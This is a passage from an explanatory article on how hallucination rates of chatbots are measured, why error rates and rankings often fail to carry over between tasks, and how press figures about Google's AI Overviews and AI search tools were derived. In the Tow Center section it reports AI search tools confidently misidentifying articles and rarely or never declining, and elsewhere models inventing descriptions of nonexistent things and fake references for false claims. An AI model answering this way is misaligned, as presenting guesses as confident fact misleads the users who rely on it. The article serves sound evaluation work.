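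Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) studied these repeated mistakes in *Too Consistent to Detect*, calling an error self-consistent if 15 further samples all had the same meaning as the model's original wrong answer. For the open model Llama 3.1 8B, semantic entropy separated wrong answers from right ones well when the wrong answers varied, with an AUROC of 0.88 on science questions and 0.92 on trivia. For self-consistent errors, the figures were 0.46 and 0.52, about the same as guessing. Larger models made far fewer errors that varied, but about the same number of self-consistent errors or slightly more.

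Agreement between answers may be harder to interpret when a model reasons at length before answering. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, measured how often two wrong answers to the same problem were identical in two sizes of Qwen3, an open model whose reasoning can be switched on or off. On a set of mathematics problems, switching reasoning on raised the share of identical pairs from 38% to 51% for the smaller model and from 30% to 49% for the larger one. The share rose in all ten comparisons, which covered five sets of mathematics and multiple-choice questions.

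Reasoning also made wrong answers much rarer. On average, the models got fewer than half of their eight tries right on 37% of problems without reasoning and on 14% with it. So a unanimous answer from a reasoning model may well be more likely to be right overall, even though its remaining mistakes are more likely to repeat. Althoubi also tried giving more weight to answers with higher confidence, but none of the 280 combinations of method, model and dataset was reliably better than a simple majority vote.

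*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) found that agreement and correctness were only weakly correlated, at 0.20 to 0.59. On graduate-level science questions, one leading model, which Althoubi identifies as GPT-4.1, was wrong 48% of the time even when at least 80% of its answers agreed. That figure comes from questions chosen for their difficulty, and it is uncertain because, as Althoubi points out, members of a university course ran the tests separately and didn't record the exact model version.

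Asking a different model can reveal some of the errors that repetition misses. Tan and colleagues found that when Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error, Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error only 9.6% of the time. But a small check in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* found that confident errors often recurred in other companies' models. The type of question may explain some of the difference, because a multiple-choice question gives two wrong models only a few wrong options to choose from. For important facts, a reliable source is a better check than another chatbot.

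### How precisely a test measures the average

The average itself is also uncertain, because a test includes only some of the questions that a tester could have asked. A 95% *confidence interval* shows how much this matters. If testers drew many sets of questions from the same source and calculated an interval from each, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true average. For an error rate *r* on *n* unrelated questions, the usual margin on either side is:

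1.96 × √(*r* × (1 − *r*) ÷ *n*)

For an error rate of 10% on 1,000 questions, the margin of error is 1.9 percentage points, so the interval runs from 8.1% to 11.9%. Halving the margin takes four times as many questions. With a million questions, the margin would be 0.06 points, but the uniform and patchy systems would still have the same score.

The formula gives too narrow an interval when questions are related. For example, SimpleQA has many questions about the founding of Colombian municipalities. A model that has learned little about Colombian history will probably get most of them wrong, so the hundredth such question adds much less information than a question on a new subject.

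If the questions come in groups of *m*, and *ρ* is the correlation between errors in the same group, the test is about as informative as this number of unrelated questions:

*n* ÷ (1 + (*m* − 1) × *ρ*)

For 1,000 questions in groups of ten and an error rate of 10%, the margin can more than triple:

| Correlation within groups | Equivalent number of unrelated questions | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|
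| 0 (unrelated) | 1,000 | 1.9 points |
| 0.2 | 357 | 3.1 points |
| 0.5 | 182 | 4.4 points |
| 1 (all right or all wrong together) | 100 | 5.9 points |

The same applies to repeated answers to one question. In Humanity's First Exam, each model gave 3,264 answers. Treating them all as unrelated would give GPT-6.2 Astra's score of 97.8% a margin of error of 0.5 points, but Kelly and colleagues report 1.5. They used a clustered bootstrap, in which a computer repeatedly draws 136 families at random from the original 136, allowing repeats, and recalculates the score each time. The spread of those scores gives the margin of error. Because each family is drawn whole, the method doesn't count related answers as independent evidence.

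The margins on the 16-answer measure are wider. GPT-6.2 Sol scored 86.9% with a margin of 5.2 points, and Gemini 4 Neon scored 85.8% with a margin of 5.8. The 1.1-point difference is too small to show which model is more reliable.

The usual formula also fails when a model makes no errors, because it then gives a margin of error of zero. A Wilson interval works better for rates near 0% or 100%. If a chatbot gets 100 unrelated questions right, the interval's upper limit for its true error rate is about 3.7%, or one answer in 27.

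## Whether the same models err at the same rate on different tasks

On its leaderboard's project page, Vectara called summaries a "good analogue" for how truthful models are overall. In its launch article, it claimed only that the results help estimate the accuracy of search-based chatbots when their search results are accurate.

The project page gives mainly practical reasons for using summaries. Outsiders don't know exactly what a model's training data contain, so Vectara considered it impossible to identify hallucinations in answers to arbitrary questions. A judge doing this without a source text would probably have to be as large as the models it was marking. A judge marking a summary is given the source and needs only to understand the language.

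These are good reasons to measure summaries, but testing the broader claim requires running the same models on other tasks too.

### When a rate carries over

A chatbot's overall error rate depends on how often it is wrong on each type of question and on how common each type is. If *w* is a type's share of all questions and *e* is the error rate on that type, then for *k* types:

overall error rate = *w*₁ × *e*₁ + *w*₂ × *e*₂ + … + *w*ₖ × *e*ₖ

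Suppose a company gives its staff an assistant and their requests fall into three types:

| Type of request | Share of requests | Error rate | Contribution to the overall rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summarise a short document | 30% | 2% | 0.6 points |
| Answer a question from a long manual | 60% | 8% | 4.8 points |
| Recall a fact without a document | 10% | 40% | 4.0 points |
| All requests | 100% | | 9.4% |

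A test of short summaries alone would give an error rate of 2%, about a fifth of the rate the staff experience. The recall questions make up a tenth of the requests but account for more than 40% of the errors.

The company needs to know both the shares and the error rates. If it knew all the shares but only the 2% rate for summaries, the overall rate could be anywhere from 0.6% to 70.6%. If it knew all three error rates but none of the shares, the overall rate could be anywhere from 2% to 40%. The rates must also come from the system the staff use, with errors counted in the same way.

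Even if the error rate itself doesn't carry over, a test may still show which of two models is better, or whether a new version is an improvement. These are three separate kinds of transfer:

- The level transfers if a model that is wrong 2% of the time on one task is wrong about 2% of the time on another.
- The ranking transfers if the model with the lower error rate on one task also has the lower rate on the other.
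- An improvement transfers if a change that reduces errors on one task reduces them on the other by a similar proportion.

A second assistant might have error rates of 3%, 6% and 20% on the three types of request. It would be worse than the first at short summaries, but its overall rate would be lower, at 6.5% against 9.4%. If 90% of requests were for short summaries and the rest were about the manual, the first assistant would be better, at 2.6% against 3.3%. One assistant is better for every mix of requests only if it is better on every type.

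An improvement can also have a smaller effect on a different mix of tasks. If the first assistant's developer cut its error rate on summaries from 2% to 1%, the company's overall rate would fall only from 9.4% to 9.1%.

### Error levels change greatly between tasks

*HALOGEN* (Ravichander, Ghela and colleagues, 2025), one of the broadest comparisons, tested 14 models from 2024 or earlier on nine tasks. For most tasks, software split each reply into small units and checked them against a suitable source. For example, it looked up software packages in a model's code in the official Python index, and titles of scientific papers in the Semantic Scholar database. The hallucination rate is the average share of units that failed the check, excluding replies in which the model declined to answer.

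The table shows seven of the tasks for three of the models. RedPajama 3B is a small open model.

| Task | GPT-4 | Llama 2 13B | RedPajama 3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summarise a news article | 3% | 3% | 16% |
| Simplify a text | 5% | 9% | 37% |
| Write code that uses software packages | 4% | 7% | 4% |
| Write a biography | 13% | 51% | 68% |
| Find references that support a false claim | 33% | 75% | 70% |
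| Count the items that meet a condition, and list them | 63% | 78% | 86% |
| Answer yes or no, and justify the answer | 86% | 58% | 39% |

GPT-4 and Llama 2 13B both had an error rate of 3% on summaries, but on biographies GPT-4's rate was 13% and Llama's was 51%. So no single formula for converting a rate on summaries into a rate on biographies could be right for both models.

The yes-or-no results measure factual accuracy less well. The correct answer was "yes" to every question about whether a number was prime, and "no" to every question about senators' education or connecting flights. A model that tends to give the same answer regardless of the question could therefore score very well or very badly, whatever it knows.

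Error rates can also differ between tasks that are almost the same. Bang and colleagues asked 13 models about things that don't exist. The right response was to say so or decline to answer. Some names were mixtures of real names for animals, plants, bacteria and medicines, while others were for businesses, events and products that language models had invented. GPT-4o treated 66% of the mixed names as real, but 19% of the names language models had invented. For Claude 3 Haiku, the figures were 69% and 10%.

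Error rates also vary among tasks in which the model works from supplied material. A copy of the FaithJudge leaderboard on Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, lists a hallucination rate for Gemini 2.5 Flash of 6.26% over all tasks but 19.44% on summaries of the FaithBench articles. Those percentages would fit 32 of 511 replies overall and 14 of 72 FaithBench summaries. If those are the actual counts, the model hallucinated in 18 of the other 439 replies, or 4.1%. Those 439 include summaries of different articles, answers to questions about a supplied text, and descriptions written from structured data.

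The task on which a model makes more errors also varies from model to model. *AraHalluEval* (Alansari and Luqman, 2025) had native speakers mark 300 answers and 100 summaries in Arabic from each of 12 models. The markers used a list of error types for each task, and the scores are average numbers of errors per reply, so they can exceed 1. Allam, a model trained mainly on English and Arabic, had an average score of 0.38 on questions and 0.22 on summaries. For Fanar, another Arabic model, the score for factual errors was higher on summaries, at about 1.2, than on questions, at 0.84.

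### Rankings hold better between similar tasks

The hallucination rates that Ravichander and colleagues published for their 14 models give these Spearman rank correlations with the ranking on summaries (a negative figure means that the two orders tend to be reversed):

| Task compared with summaries | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| Simplify a text | 0.91 |
| Write a biography | 0.79 |
| Count and list | 0.64 |
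| Find references that support a false claim | 0.20 |
| Answer yes or no, and justify the answer | −0.48 |
| Write code that uses software packages | −0.54 |

The result for code depends on small differences, since every model's rate was between 0% and 7% and seven models tied at 6%. It also depends partly on Alpaca 7B, an early open model that invented no packages but had a hallucination rate of 70% on summaries.

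Ravichander and colleagues ranked the models on a score that also accounts for refusals. They concluded that no single task was highly predictive of the others, although summarising and simplifying, which both require the model to restate a given text, were highly correlated.

Much of the 0.79 correlation between summaries and biographies comes from comparing very weak models with strong ones, so it is weaker evidence for Vectara's broader claim than it looks. The five worst summarisers had hallucination rates of 9% to 70%, and most of them also did badly on biographies. Among the other nine models, whose rates on summaries were 2% to 6%, the correlation is only 0.56.

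The lower figure is more relevant to people choosing between leading chatbots today, because those models all do fairly well. The differences among those nine models are also hard to measure. Their rates differ by at most four points, and the researchers disagreed with the automatic judge on 9 of the 100 claims from summaries that they checked by hand.

Hong, Gema and colleagues (2024), in *The Hallucinations Leaderboard*, tested 20 open models on 15 tasks. One was NQ-Open, a set of closed-book questions that people had typed into a search engine. The published scores give these correlations with the NQ-Open ranking:

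| Task compared with NQ-Open | What the model had to do | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| PopQA | Answer closed-book questions, many about obscure subjects | 0.96 |
| NQ-Swap | Answer from a document in which the true answer had been replaced by a false one | 0.76 |
| CNN/Daily Mail | Summarise a news article | 0.03 |

The models ranked almost identically on the two sets of closed-book questions, but their summary scores had almost no relationship with their ability to recall answers or their ranking on NQ-Open. However, the summary scores measured how closely the wording matched a reference summary, which is a poor test of faithfulness. SOLAR, one of the 20 models, scored 0.00, which suggests it produced no usable summaries.

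Averaging many tasks gives a less extreme result. Hong and colleagues combined the tasks into one score for factual accuracy and another for faithfulness, which covers both following instructions and using a supplied text. Across the 17 models whose combined scores they published, the rank correlation between the two was 0.70, so models that did well on one tended to do well on the other. There were large exceptions, such as Zephyr 7B, which came third for factual accuracy and tenth for faithfulness.

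The 13 models in HalluLens show a similar pattern, even though its three main tasks all test what a model does without a document:

| Tasks compared | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| Short questions (wrong share of attempts) and long answers (share of claims without support) | 0.62 |
| Short questions and things that don't exist | 0.62 |
| Long answers and things that don't exist | 0.48 |

GPT-4o ranked first on long answers, third on short questions and tenth at recognising when something doesn't exist. More factual knowledge helps with the first two tasks, but the third depends on whether a model responds that it doesn't recognise a name. GPT-4o often made up a description instead.

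Bang and colleagues also quoted Vectara's hallucination rates from December 2024 for four models that they had tested themselves:

| Model | Summaries | Claims without support in long answers | Short questions: wrong share of attempts | Short questions: wrong share of all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1.5% | 29% | 45% | 43% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.9% | 43% | 27% | 12% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 4.0% | 48% | 50% | 40% |
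| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.4% | 55% | 48% | 8% |

The models rank in the same order on summaries and long answers. On short questions, whether the order matches depends on which questions are included in the error rate's denominator. The rank correlation with summaries is 0.6 when only attempted questions are counted, but −0.8 when all questions are counted, because Llama 3.1 8B declined most of them. Four models are too few to establish a general pattern, but they show that a claim about whether a ranking transfers is ambiguous unless the error rate is defined.

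In the Arabic study, Allam had the lowest error score of the Arabic and multilingual models on both question answering and summarization. Fanar made fewer errors than Noon, Jais and Bloom when answering questions, but Alansari and Luqman singled out its high error score on summaries. The order of the models below Allam was less stable across the two tasks.

### The same models on the two best-known leaderboards

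Exact rates for two models appeared on both Vectara's old leaderboard and AA-Omniscience in the second half of 2025:

| Model | Vectara's old leaderboard, August 2025 | Vectara's new leaderboard, late 2025 | AA-Omniscience hallucination rate, November 2025 | AA-Omniscience wrong answers, share of all questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (high reasoning) | 1.4% | over 10% | 81% | 49% |
| Grok 4 | 4.8% | over 10% | 64% | 39% |

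Vectara did not state the reasoning setting for GPT-5 when it announced the new leaderboard, so that figure may be for a different setting.

On the old leaderboard, GPT-5 made fewer than a third as many unfaithful summaries as Grok 4. On AA-Omniscience, both models answered 39% of questions correctly, but GPT-5 gave about a quarter more wrong answers because it guessed more often instead of declining to answer.

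Results for the open model gpt-oss-120b also differ by task. Its error rate on Vectara's old leaderboard was 2.4%, half of Grok 4's. But on closed-book questions, Jackson and colleagues put Grok 4 in the group with more knowledge and higher reliability, and attributed gpt-oss-120b's poor net score to its high hallucination rate.

SimpleQA Verified, a different closed-book test, gives some support to Vectara's broader claim. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 each answered about 44% of its questions wrongly, and GPT-4o answered 63% wrongly. Their rates on the old leaderboard were in the same order, at 1.1%, 1.4% and 1.5%. But on 831 documents, those rates mean only about 9, 12 and 12 bad summaries, so the order could easily be due to chance.

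The two leaderboards have too few matching models for a meaningful rank correlation. With two models, the correlation can only be 1 or −1. A proper comparison would need dozens of models, each run with the same version and reasoning setting on both tests.

Google's FACTS Leaderboard avoids the problem of matching versions because it runs each model on several tasks itself. As described earlier, GPT-5 was more accurate than Claude 4.5 Opus by 25 points on closed-book questions, 8 on answers grounded in a document and 5 on questions with a search tool. Someone who saw only the closed-book result would greatly overestimate the benefit of choosing GPT-5 for work with documents.

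### Improvements may not carry over

Developers often improve a model by fine-tuning it, or training it further on selected examples. Hong and colleagues compared seven fine-tuned models with the base models they came from. The scores are averages over each group of tasks, and higher is better.

| Fine-tuned model | Change in faithfulness | Change in factual accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B Chat | +0.8 | +2.4 |
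| Vicuna 7B | −0.8 | +11.3 |
| Llama 2 13B Chat | +2.6 | +0.1 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | +4.6 | −4.7 |
| Zephyr 7B | −2.5 | −0.3 |
| OpenHermes 2.5 (Mistral 7B) | +5.3 | +2.0 |
| Falcon 7B Instruct | +0.8 | −2.8 |

The scores for faithfulness and factual accuracy both rose for three models and both fell for one. For the other three, one score rose and the other fell. A better faithfulness score therefore did little to predict whether factual accuracy had improved.

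Mistral 7B Instruct is the clearest example. Fine-tuning raised its score on CNN/Daily Mail summaries from 0.09 to 0.28, but lowered the share of closed-book trivia questions it answered correctly in TriviaQA from 71% to 52%. Some of that fall may come from the marking, which required an exact match with the reference answer. Models fine-tuned for conversation tend to answer in full sentences, which can fail an exact match even when they contain the right fact.

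Making models larger had a more consistent effect. Hong and colleagues compared the smallest and largest models in four series, and both scores were higher for the largest in every case:

| Series | Smallest and largest model | Change in faithfulness | Change in factual accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Neo | 125 million and 2.7 billion parameters | +2.2 | +4.9 |
| Bloom | 560 million and 7.1 billion | +4.1 | +5.6 |
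| Llama 2 | 7 billion and 13 billion | +1.8 | +4.4 |
| Llama 2 Chat | 7 billion and 13 billion | +3.6 | +2.1 |

How a developer improves a model therefore seems to affect which tasks it gets better at. A larger model can become better at both remembering facts and reading text, while fine-tuning may teach it to follow a document closely without adding any knowledge. These models are all small and old by current standards, so the exact changes are weak evidence about today's chatbots.

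### Why errors on different tasks may go together

The best argument that error rates partly carry over between tasks is that different tasks draw on some of the same abilities. A model needs to understand language both to summarise a report and to interpret a question, so a developer who improves that ability may reduce errors in summaries and answers alike.

Stored knowledge can also help a model use documents. Jackson and colleagues point out that a model must understand the context and acronyms in a question to search efficiently. If an engineer asks about a fault using an abbreviation the model doesn't recognise, the model may search for the wrong thing and then accurately summarise an irrelevant page. A closed-book test of engineering terms could give some warning of this, even though the engineer will always use the model with search.

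Results carry over best when the new questions closely resemble the old ones. For 86 models, Artificial Analysis found a correlation of 0.991 between net scores on the public and private questions in AA-Omniscience. Both the level and the ranking carried over almost perfectly. But the two sets cover the same subjects and use the same prompt and judge, and Jackson and colleagues chose the original public set so that models' scores on it would closely match their scores on the full set. They warn that their grouping of models as more or less reliable may not hold in other situations or for questions of a different difficulty.

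A model's general ability is an imperfect guide to how often it makes factual errors. Jackson and colleagues compared AA-Omniscience scores with an index of overall performance on reasoning, coding and other tasks. MiniMax M2 and gpt-oss-120b did well on the index but poorly on AA-Omniscience, while the older Llama 3.1 405B did the opposite. Larger open models were more accurate but did not consistently have lower hallucination rates. Greater size seems to give a model more facts without necessarily making it more likely to decline to answer when it lacks one.

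Ravichander and colleagues found a similar split between tasks. Larger models in the Llama families generally hallucinated less on four of the six tasks that called for an answer. On the three tasks where a model should have declined to answer, size made no consistent difference.

Errors on different tasks can also have different causes. Ravichander and colleagues examined 100 unsupported statements from the summaries of their better models. In 83 of them, the model had misread or garbled something in the article, for example by attaching an action to the wrong person. The other 17 introduced a fact from outside the article, and most of those came from one small model, OLMo 7B.

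When a model answers questions from memory, it has no article to misread. When models named the wrong university for an American senator, the researchers often found the correct one in a large collection of web text that they used as a stand-in for the training data. In those cases, the models had failed to recall the fact. For code, the researchers found many of the invented package names in the kind of text that models learn from. Some were the names of private files within a project, which the models had apparently confused with public packages.

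A developer could therefore reduce misreading without improving recall, or the reverse. The two error rates would still tend to fall together if developers worked on both problems at once, as the makers of leading models do. The correlation would then reflect the companies' priorities more than any necessary connection between the tasks, and it could disappear for a model designed mainly for one of them.

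### How well summaries predict answers based on search

Vectara's narrower claim has better support, because answering from search results is much like summarising an article, although real searches sometimes return bad pages. The high correlation between summarising and simplifying also suggests that rankings can carry over between tasks based on a supplied text.

Suppose a search finds a good page for 90% of questions. The first model misreads 2% of the good pages and gives a wrong answer 60% of the time when the page is bad. The second misreads 4% of the good pages but is wrong only 20% of the time when the page is bad, because it more often detects that a page doesn't answer the question.

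| | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| Errors with good pages | 0.9 × 2% = 1.8% | 0.9 × 4% = 3.6% |
| Errors with bad pages | 0.1 × 60% = 6.0% | 0.1 × 20% = 2.0% |
| All errors | 7.8% | 5.6% |

The first model would have half the error rate of the second on a summary test, yet it would misinform users more often.

Research on flawed documents suggests that this concern is realistic. Bang and colleagues discuss FaithEval, which tests models on text that lacks the answer, contains two conflicting answers or contradicts common knowledge. When the answer was missing, models frequently gave a wrong one with too much confidence. When the text contradicted common knowledge, they often relied on their training instead of the text.

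FaithEval counts it as an error when a model relies on its training instead of the text it was given, but doing so could help someone using web search when a page is wrong.

A company that wants an assistant for its own well-maintained manuals can reasonably start with a leaderboard of error rates on summaries. It would still need to test the assistant on those manuals, including some questions the manuals don't answer. For a chatbot that searches the open web, how well it searches and how it handles bad pages may matter more than a difference of one or two points on summaries.

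### Hallucination measures that disagree with each other

Rankings can differ even when the task and the replies stay the same, because researchers measure hallucination in different ways. For the task that asked for references to support a false claim, Ravichander and colleagues calculated a hallucination rate and a utility score. The hallucination rate covers only the replies that gave references. The utility score is the share of requests that the model declined, since declining was the right response.

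The two measures rank the 14 models differently, with a correlation of 0.37. Alpaca 7B came eighth on the hallucination rate because 72% of the references it gave were invented, but it came first on utility because it gave references in only 3% of its replies. Both measures are reasonable, since the first shows how far to trust a reference a model gives and the second shows how often the model will go along with a false claim.

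The ranking of automatic judges also changes from one dataset to another. Tamber and colleagues compared seven models trained specifically to detect unfaithful statements. When the models judged whole summaries, their rankings by balanced accuracy on AggreFact's older summaries and RAGTruth's newer ones had a correlation of 0.50. The first version of HHEM came second on AggreFact and sixth on RAGTruth.

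Even the choice of the best judge can depend on the statistic. On FaithBench, without labelled examples to guide the judges, o3-mini had the highest balanced accuracy, at 68.8%. HHEM had the highest F1-macro score, at 63.7%, when it checked summaries claim by claim. (F1-macro also takes account of how many of a judge's alarms are false.)

Unreliable measures can make transfer look weaker than it is. If two tests each contain random error, the correlation between them will be lower than the correlation between the abilities they measure:

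measured correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of the first test × reliability of the second)

A test's reliability is the correlation it would have with an independent repeat of itself. If two tests each have a reliability of 0.6, and the abilities they measure have a true correlation of 0.9, the measured correlation will be about 0.54. Some of the modest correlations between tasks may therefore understate how closely the models' abilities are related.

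Random error can't explain all of the differences, though. When Bang and colleagues generated three separate sets of short questions, the models' results varied by only about one percentage point on average. That is far too little to explain why GPT-4o, which did much better than Llama 3.1 405B on long answers, got 45% of the short questions it attempted wrong, compared with 27% for Llama.

Using the same judge for two tasks can instead make transfer look stronger than it is. Ravichander and colleagues used GPT-3.5 to split and check both summaries and simplified texts. If GPT-3.5 tended to reject one model's writing style, that model would look less accurate on both tasks even if it made no more mistakes than the others. The correlation of 0.91 between those tasks may therefore be partly due to the shared judge. Marking each task with a different judge, or with people, would show how much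 of it is.

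## Public claims that carry a figure from one task to another

The public often hears error rates without the details of the tests that produced them. Four widely repeated claims from 2025 and 2026 are based on real measurements, but each also depends on an assumption about how the result carries over to other questions or tasks.

### Tens of millions of wrong answers an hour

Google often places an AI-written summary, called an AI Overview, above its search results. At the request of the New York Times, the AI startup Oumi tested these overviews on the 4,326 short factual questions in SimpleQA. The Miami Herald's *How accurate are Google's AI overviews?*, a reprint of the Times article from April 2026, reports that the overviews were accurate 85% of the time in October 2025 and 91% in February 2026, after Google upgraded from Gemini 2 to Gemini 3. With that many questions, the sampling error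 is about one point either way, so chance can't explain the improvement.

The Times combined the error rate with Google's volume of more than five trillion searches a year. It concluded that Google gives tens of millions of wrong answers every hour. The arithmetic is correct:

- 5 trillion searches ÷ 8,760 hours = 571 million searches an hour
- 571 million × 9% = 51 million wrong answers an hour

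Other outlets published different error totals from the same test. TechSpot used an error rate of one in ten and got 57 million an hour. *Google's AI Overviews Produce Hundreds of Millions of Inaccurate Answers Every Day* (Chandler, 2026) gave a total of 225 billion a year, or about 26 million an hour. This figure is about half as large because Chandler assumed that only half of all searches produce an overview. A Digital Today headline put the errors at tens of millions a day instead of an hour. Search Engine Land's *Google AI Overviews* gives both "millions" a day and "tens of millions" an hour, although 51 million an hour is more than a billion a day.

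The Times total assumes an overview on every search. Ortiz, in *Why Google AI Overviews expose AI's biggest problem*, points out that many searches don't produce one, which makes the total hard to estimate. Chandler's 50% is also an assumption. Oumi's test can't show what share of searches produce an overview, because its software repeated a search several times if none appeared. The 91% is the accuracy of the overviews that Oumi managed to collect and assess.

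The total also rests on the assumption that everyday searches are as hard as SimpleQA's questions. The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds* points out that SimpleQA contains only questions that at least one AI model had already failed to answer correctly. Many searches aren't factual questions, such as when someone types a shop's name to find its website.

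The table shows how much the total depends on these two assumptions. The 9% is Oumi's result, and the other percentages are only illustrations.

| Share of searches with an overview | 9% of overviews wrong | 2% wrong | 0.5% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 51 million an hour | 11 million | 2.9 million |
| Half | 26 million | 5.7 million | 1.4 million |
| One in five | 10 million | 2.3 million | 0.6 million |

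The total would reach 20 million an hour only if 3.5% of all searches produced a wrong overview. If half of searches produce an overview, 7% of overviews would have to be wrong. That is possible, but nobody outside Google has the data to check it. Even the lowest figure in the table is more than half a million an hour, so it is fairly safe to conclude that Google gives a very large number of wrong answers.

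Everyday searches could also be harder than SimpleQA in some ways. The Times article opens with a man who asked Google when the wrestler Hulk Hogan had died. The overview he got, directly above a news story about the death, stated that there were no credible reports of it. SimpleQA's answers don't change over time, so it doesn't test how overviews handle breaking news.

Oumi also graded only the answer to the question, not the other facts in the overview. Search Engine Land describes an overview that gave the right age at death for Dick Drago but the wrong date of death. Such an overview could count as accurate, so more than 9% of overviews may have contained a factual error.

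### Google's objections

Google spokesperson Ned Adriance told the Times that the study "has serious holes". The company objected to the test questions and the use of one AI to mark another, and said that SimpleQA differs from real searches.

Google's complaint about faulty questions has some merit. OpenAI estimates that about 3% of SimpleQA's questions are faulty. If Oumi's judge marked the overview wrong on all of those, the error rate on the sound questions would be about 6%, not 9%. According to Digital Today, Google uses an approach similar to SimpleQA Verified, the corrected version. Oumi replied that Gemini models score within about three points of each other on the two versions. However, those scores are for the models, and scores for the overviews might differ by more or less between versions.

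The complaint about automatic marking matters less for accuracy than for Oumi's separate findings on citations. GPT-5 compared each overview with the reference answer, which is a fairly easy task, while a different model, HallOumi++, judged whether the cited sources supported every claim.

Oumi's staff checked small samples of both judges' verdicts by hand. On 25 accurate overviews, they found no false positives from the citation judge and about 3% false negatives. The 3% is probably a share of individual claims, since one overview in 25 would be 4%. A sample of 25 is too small to show how the judge performs across thousands of overviews on different subjects.

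Google's strongest objection is that SimpleQA doesn't reflect what people search for. Maarten Sap, who studies language models at Carnegie Mellon University, told Ortiz that this was "somewhat valid", but added that outside tests are crucial because companies have a conflict of interest. SimpleQA Verified has the same problem, because its questions are also deliberately hard. Google could settle this by letting independent markers check overviews from a random sample of real searches. David Bader, a data scientist at the New Jersey Institute of Technology, told Ortiz that the company had not published independently verified accuracy data.

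The Times article also mentions a Google test in which Gemini 3 gave incorrect information 28% of the time. The test, which the article doesn't name, measured the model without Google's search results, so the 28% isn't an error rate for AI Overviews. If the figure covers every question the model failed to answer correctly, it also includes those it declined to answer. Chandler writes that Gemini 3 is wrong in 28% of "queries", which readers could easily take to mean Google searches, although he adds that the model does better with search.

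Oumi's result does support the narrower claim that AI Overviews gave the expected answer to about nine in ten difficult factual questions in February 2026, a higher share than in the previous October. In a separate article, The Decoder reports similar scores for other systems with web access, with 90% for a version of GPT-4o with search and 95.1% for GPT-5 Thinking with search. None of these figures shows whether people would get more correct information from ordinary search results.

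### Correct answers with unsupported claims

Oumi also found that 37% of the correct overviews in October contained at least one claim that the cited sources didn't fully support. By February, the share had risen to 56%.

Oumi calls an overview trustworthy if it is both correct and fully supported. The published percentages imply that the trustworthy share fell from about 54% in October (85% × 63%) to 40% in February (91% × 44%). Oumi's own figure for February is 39%. Of the individual claims, 67% had support.

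Unsupported claims can be true, so this finding doesn't mean that a third of the claims were false. Oumi compared the claims only with the passages that Google's links pointed to and each page's title and address. Gemini may have relied on another part of the page, or on a page it didn't cite. The finding is best read as a measure of how easily a user can check an overview by following its links.

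A good source doesn't guarantee a correct answer either. When Oumi asked what year the cellist Yo-Yo Ma entered the Classical Music Hall of Fame, the overview linked to the organisation's website, which lists him. But its answer was that there was no record of his induction.

### The 60% error rate for AI search

The Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University tested eight AI search tools in February 2025. Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Search Has a Citation Problem* reports that the tools answered more than 60% of the queries incorrectly. In July 2026, WIRED cited the study as finding that over 60% of AI search responses are inaccurate.

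The researchers tested whether the tools could identify news articles from excerpts, rather than asking them ordinary questions. They took ten articles from each of 20 news publishers, copied an excerpt from each article and asked all eight tools to identify its headline, publisher, date and web address, for a total of 1,600 queries. They then checked whether each reply had the right article, publisher and address. A reply that named the right article and publisher but gave a broken link counted as partially incorrect.

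This is a reasonable test of whether a tool can find and credit a news story, but a poor guide to how often the same tool would be wrong about a museum's opening hours or a drug's side effects. The researchers acknowledge that the test may not reflect typical use, and they did not intend the findings to apply to all models or news organisations.

Some coverage left out that limit. beSpacific's *AI search engines fail accuracy test, study finds 60% error rate* quotes a TechSpot article that began by saying how hard it is to put a number on AI accuracy, then added, "A research team claims it now has those numbers." Fortune (2025) was more careful, reporting that AI search engines were wrong over 60% of the time "when citing news".

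The average also combines very different error rates. Perplexity answered 37% of its queries incorrectly, and Grok 3 answered 94% incorrectly. Grok 3 also gave 154 citations that led to error pages. On Vectara's old test of summaries, Grok 3 had a hallucination rate of 2.1%, according to a source quoted by Lenz, a claim-checking website. Neither 94% nor 2.1% is a general error rate for Grok 3, because each was measured on a single task.

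To judge how bad 60% is, a reader would also need the error rate of people doing the same task. The study doesn't include that, but it does allow a comparison with Google. The researchers used only excerpts for which an ordinary Google search returned the original article among its first three results, so a person who searched for any of them would see the right article.

The test used only excerpts that Google could find, which makes the tools' failures more striking but also makes the comparison one-sided. For a fair baseline, researchers would choose excerpts without checking them in Google first, give people the same excerpts and a time limit, and mark their answers by the same rules. Some people would probably link to a copy of the article on a site such as Yahoo News, as several of the AI tools did.

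Some publishers also blocked the tools' crawlers, the programs that collect web pages. The researchers expected the tools to decline to answer when they couldn't reach an article, but most seldom did. ChatGPT misidentified 134 of its 200 excerpts, expressed doubt in only 15 replies and never declined, but Copilot declined more often than it answered.

The paid tools Perplexity Pro and Grok 3 gave more correct answers than their free versions, but also more wrong ones, mainly because they declined to answer less often.

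The researchers contacted all the companies. Only OpenAI and Microsoft replied, and neither addressed the specific findings. OpenAI said it had worked with publishers to improve its citations, and Microsoft said it respects websites' instructions to crawlers.

The study gives good evidence that AI search tools were bad at identifying news articles in early 2025, and that most of them guessed instead of reporting failure. By July 2026, the results were 17 months old, so they were weak evidence about the tools WIRED's readers were using, even for that task.

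### Hallucination rates under 2%

While the Tow Center's figure makes AI search look worse than the evidence supports, people have used Vectara's test of summaries to make chatbots look much better. Journalist Lance Ulanoff did so in TechRadar's *Hallucinations are dropping in ChatGPT*, from March 2025. He had asked people on social media how often AI hallucinates, and popular answers were 25% and 30% of the time. He then cited Vectara's leaderboard as evidence that some leading models' hallucinations were "down to under 2%", without explaining that the models were summarising texts they had been given.

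The polls asked about AI answers in general, so the two sets of figures don't measure the same thing. The comparison is valid only if a model is as accurate when recalling a fact as when reading it in a document.

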